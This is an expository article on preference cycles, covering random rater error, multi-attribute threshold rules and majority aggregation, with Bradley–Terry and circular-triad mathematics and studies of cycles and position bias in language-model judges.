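# Three sources of preference cycles: random error, multi-attribute comparison and the pooling of different people

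## What a preference cycle is and three ways it can arise

A preference cycle is a set of pairwise preferences that returns to its start, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Psychologists and economists study cycles in the choices of individuals, and voting theorists study them in the decisions of groups. Cycles also matter to AI developers, who often train language models, the programs behind chatbots, by showing people two answers at a time and adjusting the model toward the ones they pick. The people who supply these comparisons are called raters. A learner is any system that infers preferences from comparisons, from a simple fitted ranking to a large neural network.

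The usual learner gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. These numbers can't represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

### Why no score can reproduce a cycle

Take three options and one comparison of each pair:

- A over B
- B over C
- C over A

Suppose a learner looks for scores s_A, s_B and s_C such that the preferred option in each pair has the higher score. The first comparison requires s_A > s_B and the second requires s_B > s_C. Together they force s_A > s_C. The third comparison requires s_C > s_A, and no three numbers can satisfy both. The same thing shows up in the differences. Whatever the scores are,

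(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0,

because every term cancels, while the cycle needs all three brackets to be positive. Spacing the scores differently does not help, and neither does a cleverer way of computing them. A neural network with billions of weights that ends in one number per option runs into the same sum.

The three comparisons are not transitive. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) pointed out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that any model which assigns a single value to each option, and lets the higher value win, must produce transitive preferences, however it arrives at the values. Utility in economics is such a value, so if a person's preferences cycle, economists have no utility to measure.

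Conversely, if a judge has compared every pair in a finite set, with no ties and no cycles, a score can represent those preferences. Some option must beat all the others. If none did, one could keep stepping from each option to one that beats it, and because the set is finite, this would eventually lead back to an option already visited, forming a cycle. The unbeaten option gets the highest score and is set aside, and the same procedure is repeated with the rest. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, leaving ties aside, a score can capture the majority preferences of a group of raters if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. The score only has to be higher, by any margin, for whichever answer more than half of the raters prefer, so the impossibility of scoring a cycle does not depend on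 a particular formula.

The smallest preference cycle has three options and is called a circular triad. Cycles can be longer, but if every pair of options has been compared, a longer cycle always contains three options that form a circular triad. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circular triad; if A beats C, then A, C and D do. Longer cycles can be shortened in the same way, one step at a time, and Liu and colleagues prove the general case. Checking every set of three options is therefore enough to determine whether a complete set of comparisons contains a cycle.

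### Choice probabilities and the Bradley–Terry model

So far each pair has had one answer. Real judges sometimes change their answer when asked the same question twice, and different judges disagree. We can therefore record a choice probability, written P(A over B), which is either the share of occasions on which one person picks A over B or the share of people who do. Tversky used the first reading and counted a person as preferring A to B when that person picked A more than half the time. Liu and colleagues use the second. The two readings can be confused because they share the same notation. A value of two thirds may describe one person who picks A on two days out of three, or three people of whom two always pick A.

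Weak stochastic transitivity is the counterpart of transitivity for choice probabilities. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The condition depends only on which side of one half each probability falls. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) remark in *Transitivity of Preferences* that it therefore doesn't distinguish between an option that wins with probability 0.500001 and one that wins every time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, the condition fails because A beats C only one third of the time.

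Most learners go further and assume a formula that ties the probabilities to scores. In the Bradley–Terry model,

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half. When A is ahead by 1, it is about 0.73, and when A is ahead by 2, about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can therefore give the same comparisons even if one likes every option and the other likes none. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at it independently in 1929.

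The model is attractive because it turns many comparisons into one score per option. Cattelan notes that people find it easier to compare two things than to put a long list in order. The person running the study usually wants the ordered list, though, and the scores provide it. They also save work, because a hundred options make 4,950 pairs but need only a hundred scores. Once a learner has the scores, it can predict the result for a pair that nobody compared.

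The saving is even larger when training language models, because nobody could list all the possible answers to a question, let alone compare them in pairs. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that assigns a single number to each answer, so that the answers raters preferred score higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers. A single number suits this second step well because it gives the training procedure something to maximise.

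Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce a cycle. The formula sets the difference s_A − s_B equal to the logarithm of the odds that A wins. In the cycle where each option beats the next two thirds of the time, the odds are two to one for each pair, so each difference would have to be about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to about 2.08, but they have to add up to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, every option wins exactly as often as it loses, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair. Someone who looked only at the fitted scores would conclude that the raters had no preference among the options, although they had a clear preference on every pair.

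### A slip, a rule and three friends

A mistake is the simplest way to get a cycle. A teacher compares three essays in pairs, and she thinks A is best, then B, then C. She correctly marks A over B and B over C, but at the end of a long afternoon she ticks C over A by mistake. Her record is now a cycle, even though her preferences are transitive. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, warns of this problem in the training of language models, where the quality of raters' answers may decline over a long session. A mistake doesn't always produce a cycle. If the teacher had gone wrong on A and B instead, her record would have given the ranking B, A, C, which is incorrect but has no cycle.

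Suppose a buyer is choosing between three kettles. Kettle A is the best made and costs 130 euros, B is somewhat less good and costs 115, and C is the plainest and costs 100. When comparing two kettles, the buyer takes the cheaper one if the prices differ by more than 20 euros, and otherwise takes the better one. A and B differ by 15 euros, so the buyer takes A. B and C also differ by 15, so the buyer takes B. But A and C differ by 30, so the buyer takes C.

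The buyer would give the same three answers tomorrow and could defend each of them, so none of them is a mistake. Tversky described an employer who chooses between job applicants in the same way. The employer picks the more intelligent applicant unless the test scores are so close that the gap might be measurement error, and in that case picks the more experienced one. This is a sensible way to treat an unreliable test. The cycle arises because small differences, each reasonable to ignore, add up to a difference that is too large to ignore.

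The third way is to combine several rankings. Three friends are choosing among restaurants A, B and C. From best to worst, Nora ranks them A, B, C; Omar ranks them B, C, A; and Paul ranks them C, A, B. They vote on each pair. Nora and Paul prefer A to B, Nora and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Paul prefer C to A. Every vote goes two to one, and the votes form a cycle although no single friend's preferences do. This pattern is called a majority cycle, and the paradox is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Regenwetter and colleagues observe that one person whose ranking changes from one occasion to the next can produce the same totals.

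### The same record from each

The teacher, the buyer and the friends all produce the same record of pairwise winners: A over B, B over C, C over A. A learner who sees only this record cannot tell which of the three causes produced the cycle.

People who study cycles often assume in advance where they come from. Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a strict ranking, so in their theory cycles can arise only from disagreement between raters, never from someone like the kettle buyer. Tversky was looking for people like the kettle buyer, so he designed his options to bring out rules like theirs. A cycle in the totals is compatible both with preferences that vary over time and with preferences that no ranking fits even at a single moment. Regenwetter and colleagues object that researchers have too readily treated the two as one by calling both "inconsistent".

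Even a record with very few cycles is not reliable evidence that a person, like the tired teacher, has a real ranking and slips only now and then. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that people who choose by a partly random procedure, with no fixed ranking, can also produce few cycles.

Even when a learner has good reason to think a cycle came from an error, it cannot tell from the cycle which comparison was wrong. Reversing the third comparison gives the ranking A, B, C, reversing the first gives B, C, A, and reversing the second gives C, A, B. All three repairs are equally small. They are also the rankings of Nora, Omar and Paul, each of whom agrees with two of the majority votes and disagrees with one. So a learner that repairs the friends' cycle by reversing one comparison has in effect chosen one friend's ranking and discarded the other two.

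### What a correction is for

The word "correct" suggests that there is a right answer and that the data differ from it. In the teacher's case, the right answer is her actual ranking, which one line of her record gets wrong. Recovering the ranking means finding out which line that is, and asking her again when she has rested would be a good start.

The buyer has no single ranking of the kettles for a learner to recover. A learner that disregards the choice of C over A will recommend the 130-euro kettle to someone who would take the cheaper one if offered both. The data are correct, so the model has to drop its assumption that each kettle has one score. It needs to include price, quality and the 20-euro threshold. A learner that has found the buyer's rule can predict their choice between two kettles they have never seen. Only the buyer can say whether they would want to keep the rule after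 seeing the cycle it produces.

The friends' votes are also accurate, and the error is to treat them as one person's preferences. A learner that recorded who cast each vote could represent all three rankings without contradiction, and it could send each friend to a different restaurant if each were eating alone. If they must eat together, they need a procedure such as taking turns or drawing lots. Choosing between procedures is a question of fairness, which more comparisons would not answer.

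A learner can avoid the contradiction, whatever its cause, by dropping the scores and estimating the preference probability for each pair of options directly. Liu and colleagues recommend this approach over reward models for that reason. The resulting model can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles. But it will reproduce the teacher's slip as accurately as the buyer's rule, and from the friends' votes it will learn the two-to-one majorities but not that three people cast them.

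## A judge with a ranking who makes mistakes

The teacher in the last section ranks three essays A, B, C and ticks the wrong box on one pair. How often a judge like her produces a cycle depends on how often she makes mistakes and on which pairs. We first assume that she judges each pair separately, so a mistake on one pair doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another.

### One error rate for every pair

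Let e be her error rate, the probability that she reports the opposite of her own preference on a pair. She can get each of the three pairs right or wrong, which makes eight possible records, and two of the eight are cycles. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A appears when she gets the two neighbouring pairs right and reverses A and C. The probability of this is (1 − e)²e. The opposite cycle, B over A, C over B, A over C, appears when she reverses both neighbouring pairs and gets A and C right, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is

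(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)[(1 − e) + e] = e(1 − e).

An error rate of 0.1 therefore gives a cycle in 9% of triples, and an error rate of 0.2 gives 16%. A judge who guesses has an error rate of 0.5 and produces a cycle in 25% of triples, because all eight records are then equally likely.

The other six records are rankings, and five of them differ from the judge's own. With an error rate of 0.2, she gets all three pairs right 51.2% of the time and produces a cycle 16% of the time. In the remaining 32.8%, her record is a ranking other than her own. So about two thirds of the records that contain a mistake show no cycle.

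The result also depends heavily on the assumption that her errors on different pairs are independent. Suppose she reads each essay once, while tired, forms a poor estimate of its quality and then compares her estimates. Her answers may be badly wrong, but they will never cycle, because her estimate of each essay stays the same throughout. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, a method that shuffles the options at random and answers every comparison according to the shuffled order. It produces no cycles, yet it uses no information about the options. Cattelan warns that comparisons by the same person may well be dependent, and reviews models that allow for this by giving a person's comparisons a shared random component whenever they have an option in common. A low cycle rate is therefore good evidence of a low error rate only if there is reason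 to think the errors are independent.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

A teacher is less likely to confuse her best essay with her worst than with her second best, so a single error rate for all pairs is unrealistic. In the Bradley–Terry model, errors become rarer as the gap between two scores grows. The algebra is simplest with weights, w = exp(s), because the probability of choosing A over B is then A's share of their combined weight, w_A / (w_A + w_B). For three options with weights w1, w2 and w3, the probability of the cycle 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 is

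w1/(w1 + w2) × w2/(w2 + w3) × w3/(w3 + w1).

The opposite cycle has the same three denominators, and its numerators are w2, w3 and w1, so the product is the same. Adding the two gives

2·w1·w2·w3 / [(w1 + w2)(w2 + w3)(w1 + w3)].

If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the judge picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and A over C four times in five. The formula gives a cycle rate of 16/90, or 17.8%. A judge who made a mistake one third of the time on every pair would have a cycle rate of 22.2%, so being more accurate on A and C removes about a fifth of the cycles.

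If A is far ahead of the others, cycles almost disappear, because each of the three options must lose once in a cycle and A rarely loses. With weights of 100, 2 and 1, the rate is 1.3%, although the judge still wrongly picks C over B one time in three.

### How high the rate can go

The Bradley–Terry model and the constant error rate both satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. This condition limits the rate of cycles to 25%, whatever the exact formula for errors.

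Write p for the probability of A over B, q for B over C and r for A over C. The cycle rate is

pq(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)r = pq − r(p + q − 1).

Since p and q are both at least one half, p + q − 1 is never negative, so the rate cannot rise as r rises. The rate is highest when r takes the lowest value the condition allows, which is the larger of p and q. If that is p, the rate is pq − p(p + q − 1) = p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

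Weak stochastic transitivity only requires r to be at least one half. Setting r to exactly one half gives a cycle rate of 1/4 + (p − 1/2)(q − 1/2), which reaches 50% when p and q are both 1. For example, a buyer might always take the better of two similarly priced kettles but toss a coin when the price gap is too large to decide. If only A and C have such a gap, the buyer always takes A over B and B over C, and the choices form a cycle whenever the coin favours C over A.

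People whose valuations vary can also produce cycles slightly more than 25% of the time. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, the working paper behind their 2012 article, study a person who draws a fresh value for each of the two options at every comparison and picks the higher draw. They prove that such a person produces cycles at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. For example, suppose A is worth 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B is worth 1, 6 or 8, and C is worth 3, 5 or 7, so that all three average 5. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, and the cycle rate is (5/9)³ + (4/9)³, or 25.9%. The choice probabilities themselves form a cycle, so this person has no underlying ranking.

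### Which way the cycle runs

The two directions of a cycle are equally likely in the Bradley–Terry model, but not when the error rate is constant. At an error rate of 0.2, the cycle that requires one mistake has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, and the cycle that requires two has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, so the first is four times as common. At an error rate of 0.1, it is nine times as common.

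The difference comes from the odds on the most distant pair. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so if A is favoured over B by two to one and B over C by two to one, A is favoured over C by four to one. A constant error rate of 0.2 gives odds of four to one on every pair, although multiplying would give sixteen to one for A over C. Mistakes on A and C are therefore more common than in the Bradley–Terry model, and a mistake on that pair alone creates the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. In Thurstone's older model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, the two directions are almost equally likely. If neighbouring options are half a unit apart on its scale, the probabilities are 7.6% and 8.0%.

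This matters because researchers have treated a lopsided count as a sign of truly cyclic preferences. They reasoned that random mistakes should produce cycles in both directions about equally often, so a large surplus in one direction must have a systematic cause. Regret theory offered a possible one. It assumes that people compare what two gambles would pay in the same event and give extra weight to large differences, which can lead to a cycle in one particular direction.

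Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, designed an experiment to exclude several other explanations for apparently cyclic choices, and still found systematic violations of transitivity. For one set of three gambles, the choices of 46 of 200 participants cycled in one direction, and nobody's cycled in the other.

In *Intransitive cycles*, Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) argued that random error could explain such results. Their model gives each of the three choices its own error rate and allows people's true preferences to differ. In the first of their two new experiments, a model that allowed for truly cyclic preferences performed no better than one in which everybody had a ranking. They concluded from both experiments that the cycles came from random error.

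Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, show how such a model handles the 46 cycles. They fit the data with no cyclic preferences at all. In the fit, 79% of participants share one ranking. These people make mistakes 1% of the time on the middle and bottom gambles, 9% on the top and middle gambles, and 31% on the top and bottom gambles. The probability that someone has this ranking and reverses only the top and bottom gambles is

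0.79 × 0.99 × 0.91 × 0.31 = 0.22,

or about 44 people in 200. A few people with other rankings bring the predicted number of cycles to 46. The opposite cycle would require most participants to make mistakes on the two easy pairs, and the model predicts fewer than one case.

The fit is very good, but the error rates are odd. We would expect people to be most reliable when comparing gambles at opposite ends of their ranking, but in this fit they are least reliable there. Someone with these error rates would produce a cycle 28% of the time, more than strong stochastic transitivity allows. Such a person is possible, as the buyer with the coin shows, because the top and bottom gambles may differ in ways that are hard to weigh against each other. But if errors always become rarer as gambles get further apart in the ranking, these error rates can't explain the 46 cycles.

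Birnbaum and Schmidt fit the same data equally well by assuming that 23% of participants had a truly cyclic preference and that nobody made mistakes. These data can't be used to tell the two explanations apart because the full model has ten unknowns (three error rates and seven free population shares), and the data supply only seven independent numbers, the counts for eight possible patterns of choice that must add up to 200. Researchers need a separate measure of the error rates, which they can get by asking people the same questions again. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, analyzed such repeated answers for eleven sets of three gambles and found convincing evidence of truly cyclic preferences in three of the sets, so random error does not explain every cycle in experiments with gambles.

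### Counting circular triads

With more than three options, a judge's record can contain more than one circular triad. In 1940, the statistician Maurice Kendall and the psychologist Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting them. Their method applies when the judge has compared every pair once and declared no ties.

The number of circular triples can be calculated from the options' win totals alone, without inspecting every triple. If a triple is not circular, exactly one of its options beats the other two. An option with w wins beats both other options in w(w − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options that it beats. Adding this up over all options gives the number of triples that are not circular, and subtracting that sum from the total number of triples gives the number that are.

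Suppose the teacher ranks five essays A, B, C, D, E and makes a single mistake in ten comparisons, marking E over A.

| Essay | Beats | Wins | Triples it tops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Five essays make ten triples. Seven have a winner, so the other three are circular. They are the triples that contain A, E and one of the essays between them.

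Kendall and Babington Smith then divided the count by the largest number possible. As Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, explains, the way to get as many circular triads as possible is to spread the wins as evenly as possible. For n options the maximum is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistency is

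1 − (number of circular triads) / (largest possible number).

The coefficient equals 1 when there are no circular triads and 0 when there are as many as possible. Five essays allow at most five circular triads, and the teacher's judgments contain three, so the teacher's coefficient is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

A judge who guesses makes a quarter of all triples circular on average. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so the expected number of circular ones is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/24. For five essays this is 2.5, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5. The teacher got nine answers out of ten right, but her coefficient is lower than this. If her one mistake had been to mark B over A, there would have been no circular triads and her coefficient would have been 1. A single mistake creates one circular triad for every option ranked between the two she reversed, so with few options the coefficient depends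 as much on where mistakes fall as on how many there are.

With many options, a guessing judge produces nearly as many circular triads as possible. For 100 options, the expected count is 40,425 and the maximum is 41,650, or about 26% of all triples. Researchers who want to detect a judge exceeding the 25% limit of strong stochastic transitivity therefore need to study small sets, or ask about the same three options many times.

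The method needs changing if judges may declare ties. A judge who calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C has given inconsistent answers without producing a cycle. Kułakowski counts such triples as inconsistent too. With four options, up to four triples can then be inconsistent instead of two, so the old maximum no longer holds. He derives a new maximum and extends the coefficient to ties.

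### What happens as options are added

A constant error rate makes the same share of triples circular whatever the number of options. In the Bradley–Terry model the result depends on where the new options fall. Suppose the options form a ladder, with each weight double the next one down. A judge confuses neighbours one time in three, as with the weights 4, 2 and 1, but hardly ever confuses options that are ten steps apart. The expected numbers of circular triads are very different:

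| Options | All triples | Guessing | Constant error rate of 0.2 | Ladder of doubling weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 120 | 30 | 19.2 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 161,700 | 40,425 | 25,872 | about 100 |

Pokharel and colleagues prove the general result. If Bradley–Terry scores are equally spaced, with the same gap between neighbours however many options there are, the expected number of circular triads grows in proportion to n. The number of triples grows in proportion to n³, so the circular share shrinks in proportion to 1/n². (Their formula for this share has the number of pairs in its denominator by mistake. It should be the number of triples, as in their explanation of it.)

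In a triple whose top and bottom options are d steps apart on the ladder, the judge can create a cycle by reversing the top and bottom options or by reversing both neighbouring pairs. Either way, the probability falls exponentially with d. So each option takes part in only a limited number of likely cycles, all with nearby options, and adding distant options hardly changes that number. Each new option at the end of the ladder therefore adds roughly as many circular triads as the one before it.

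Pokharel and colleagues simulate a judge who compares 30 ranked options and misorders neighbouring ones about 43% of the time. That is little better than guessing, yet the coefficient of consistency is about 0.86, meaning only about 4% of triples are circular. A high coefficient for a long list may only show that most of the options were easy to tell apart.

For a judge with a constant error rate, the expected coefficient instead falls as options are added. With an error rate of 0.2, it is 0.84 for three options, 0.52 for ten and 0.38 for a hundred, and it approaches 0.36 as the list grows. It falls even though the judge is equally careful throughout, because the largest possible share of circular triads is smaller for longer lists. Comparing two judges by their coefficients is therefore misleading unless they judged the same number of options, and preferably the same options.

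The share of circular triads falls on the ladder because adding options makes the ladder longer. If the new options have scores in the same range as the old ones, they crowd together and the share need not fall. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026) analyse this case in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*. They assume that the options are a random sample from a fixed population and that the choice probability for each pair depends on the two options. The expected share of circular triads is then the same for any number of options, including in a Bradley–Terry version of their model.

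Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share stayed roughly constant for AI judges as the number of options grew, unlike on the ladder. But they varied the number by taking random subsets of one fixed set. Every triple in the full set is equally likely to be included, so the average share would stay about the same for any judge, even one who followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

The main theorem in Chatterjee and Bhattacharya's paper concerns how much the count of circular triads varies by chance. They find three cases:

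- If some options tend to be in more circular triads than others, the typical variation grows in proportion to n to the power 2.5. Much of it comes from the draw of the options, since a batch with many close competitors will contain more cycles.
- If every option tends to be in equally many, as with a constant error rate, the variation grows in proportion to n².
- If the judge guesses on every pair, it grows only in proportion to n to the power 1.5.

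For 100 options, their formulas give a standard deviation of about 177 circular triads for a guessing judge and about 690 for a judge with an error rate of 0.2. Using the guessing judge's formula for the other judge's count would make the margin of error about four times too narrow. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya therefore test which of the three cases applies before constructing a confidence interval for the coefficient of consistency. They prove that the interval has the right coverage in all three cases once the number of options is large enough.

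A researcher can estimate the share of circular triads without having every pair compared. Pokharel and colleagues point out that if each pair has the same independent chance of being selected, the triples with all three comparisons present are a fair sample of all triples. With 100 options, selecting 40% of the pairs leaves 6.4% of the triples complete, or more than 10,000.

Collecting more pairs makes the final ranking more stable without making the judge more consistent. Pokharel and colleagues simulated pairs of independent runs and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of options that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the coefficient of consistency held at 0.5, tau was about 0.55 for 20 options and 0.79 for 100. Each option in the larger set had 99 comparisons instead of 19, so mistakes were more likely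 to cancel out.

### Asking the same judge again

Repeating each comparison does reduce the rate of cycles. Suppose the teacher judges every pair five times, with a fresh chance of error each time, and the learner keeps the answer she gives most often. This answer is wrong only if she makes at least three mistakes in five. With an error rate of 0.2 the probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

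Putting 0.058 into e(1 − e) gives a cycle rate of about 5.5%, down from 16%. Three judgments per pair would give 9.3%, and eleven would give 1.2%.

Repeating each comparison helps less when the options are close. With the Bradley–Terry weights of 4, 2 and 1, five judgments per pair reduce the cycle rate from 17.8% to 7.8%. If a judge has no preference and guesses, the rate stays at 25% however often each pair is judged. Repetition also fails if the mistakes aren't independent. A teacher who has misread one essay will misjudge it every time, and one who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it. Asking five different people once each is no substitute for asking one judge five times, because the majority votes of different people can form a cycle, as the three friends' did.

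Repeating only the comparisons that belong to a cycle requires fewer judgments, but it would leave most of the faulty records uncorrected because they have no cycle. Repeating every pair five times corrects many of these as well. With an error rate of 0.2, it reduces the share of triples with a wrong but orderly ranking from 32.8% to about 11%.

Even two judgments per pair are enough to predict how many cycles a judge's errors should produce. The judge gives the same answer twice by being right both times or wrong both times, so the agreement rate is

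(1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

The disagreement rate is therefore 2e(1 − e), twice the cycle rate. A researcher can halve the disagreement rate to get the expected cycle rate without working out e.

Birnbaum and Schmidt asked 314 students to choose between the same two gambles on two occasions, and 229 of them, or 73%, gave the same answer both times. If all the disagreement was error, the error rate was about 0.16, and the expected cycle rate is half the 27% disagreement rate, or 13.5%. This assumes that the error rate is the same for every pair. If errors are rarer between options that are further apart in the ranking, halving the average disagreement rate overestimates the cycle rate. For example, if options are chosen in proportion to weights of 4, 2 and 1, half the average disagreement rate is 20.1%, while the true cycle rate is 17.8%.

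The same students also made the two other choices needed to complete the triple. Their answers on the two occasions differed 23%, 27% and 24% of the time for the three pairs. Half the average is 12.4%, which is roughly how often error alone would produce cycles if every student had a ranking. The students produced cycles 14.4% of the time on the first occasion and 15.7% on the second, so error can account for most of them. Birnbaum and Schmidt found that a model in which every student had a ranking fitted these data acceptably. When they also allowed for cyclic preferences, they estimated that about 3% of the students had them, but the improvement in fit was too small to rule out chance.

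## Language models as judges of pairs

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, which reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. They can use its verdicts to rank competing models on a leaderboard or to train a new one. An AI judge doesn't get tired and normally has no memory of its earlier verdicts, so we might expect its mistakes to be as independent as the last section assumed. If they are, random error should account for its cycles, and asking again should remove them.

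### How often AI judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured preference cycles in two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which newer models have since replaced. They used AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions with answers from many models. For each instruction, the judge compared three models' answers two at a time. The researchers chose four sets of three models, which differed in how far apart the models were on AlpacaEval's leaderboard.

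| Models, from best to worst | Gaps in quality | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | both large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | large, small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | small, large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | both small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

If each model errs at the same rate on every pair, GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rates imply mistakes on 4% to 9% of pairs, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's imply mistakes on 30% to 35%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rates are close to 25%, the share of triples that would form cycles if a judge guessed at random.

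GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles when the models it judged were closer in quality, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they extended the analysis to every set of three from 20 models. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no such pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell the answers apart, since most of the competing models followed instructions better than it did.

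GPT-4-Turbo's cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged its preferences over all instructions. None of the 1,140 possible triples of the twenty models was cyclic in the averages. Averaging would cancel out random errors, but it would also cancel out genuine cycles that run in opposite directions on different instructions. The result therefore doesn't settle what caused the cycles.

The averages still departed from the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against those of Claude 3 Opus. Under the model, GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Xu and colleagues call this a mild violation of transitivity. However, a judge with a strict ranking on every instruction could produce these three figures if its rankings differed between instructions.

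AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rate against one fixed opponent, so such departures can change the ranking. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the opponent in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Some of these changes may be swaps between models that are nearly tied. Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.95 to 0.96.

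*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports cycle rates for newer judges on RewardBench 2, a test set that supplies one good answer and three worse ones for each question. Each judge compared all six pairs of answers. The share of questions with at least one cycle among the four answers ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

These percentages count questions with a cycle among four answers, whereas GPT-4-Turbo's counts cyclic triples, so the two aren't directly comparable even though they look similar. Four answers contain four triples, which gives more chances for a cycle. A judge who guessed, without declaring ties, would produce a cycle on 62.5% of questions, because only 24 of the 64 possible records are rankings. If there are no ties, one or two of the four triples in a record with a cycle are cyclic, so the newer judges' figures correspond to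 roughly 1% to 4% of triples. That is lower than GPT-4-Turbo's rate, but the newer judges may have had an easier task, and they could declare ties, which they did on about 8% of pairs.

### Favouring the first answer

Many AI judges have a position bias, which means they favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The number of cycles this bias produces can depend on how the researcher orders the answers in each pair. In the extreme case, a judge always picks the answer shown first. If A appears before B, B before C, and A before C, its verdicts give the ranking A, B, C. If C appears before A instead, they form a cycle. If the order is random for each pair, a quarter of triples are cyclic, the same share as if the judge guessed at random.

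The usual remedy for position bias is to ask for each comparison in both orders. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't help, because the bias pushes the verdict the same way every time. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model but adds 1.5 to the score of whichever answer comes first, and A's true score is 0.4 higher than B's. A wins with probability 0.87 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second. The average is 0.56, which correctly puts A ahead.

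This works for a bonus of any size, as long as both answers in a pair get the same bonus for coming first. It also requires probabilities. If the learner records only which answer was more likely to win in each order, A and B get one win each, and the record doesn't show that A is better.

Xu and colleagues calculated probabilities from the model's output and averaged them over both orders. Averaging cancels an equal bonus for the answer shown first, so such a bonus can't explain the cycles in the table. Compared with showing each pair in a single random order, using both orders reduced the number of cycles by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its preference on at least one of the three pairs when the order was reversed. Its averaged probabilities were often close to one half, where a tiny difference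 decides which answer wins.

GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where reversing the order of the answers changed none of its three preferences. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause, and suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. They don't test this explanation, and a judge could also react to an accidental feature of a particular pair of answers, whichever order they appear in.

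Cycles were more common where the judge's choices depended more on the order of the answers, a problem called position bias. This doesn't show how many of the cycles position bias caused, because both are more likely when the answers are similar in quality. The two also don't always change together. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles. Letting it declare ties made both worse, and giving it a checklist reduced cycles only slightly.

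### Would the cycles vanish on repetition?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the newer judges' cycles mainly to random error. They assume a hidden ranking and a constant error rate, and show that a wrong verdict between two answers far apart in that ranking tends to belong to more cycles than a correct one. Verdicts that conflict with the overall order are therefore good candidates for removal.

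They check this by simulating judges who compare 8 to 12 answers and make mistakes 10% to 30% of the time. On average, 85% of the verdicts that their method removed were mistakes, compared with 20% of all verdicts. This is good evidence that the method works if cycles come from random error. The simulation can't show that real cycles come from random error, because it included no other source of cycles.

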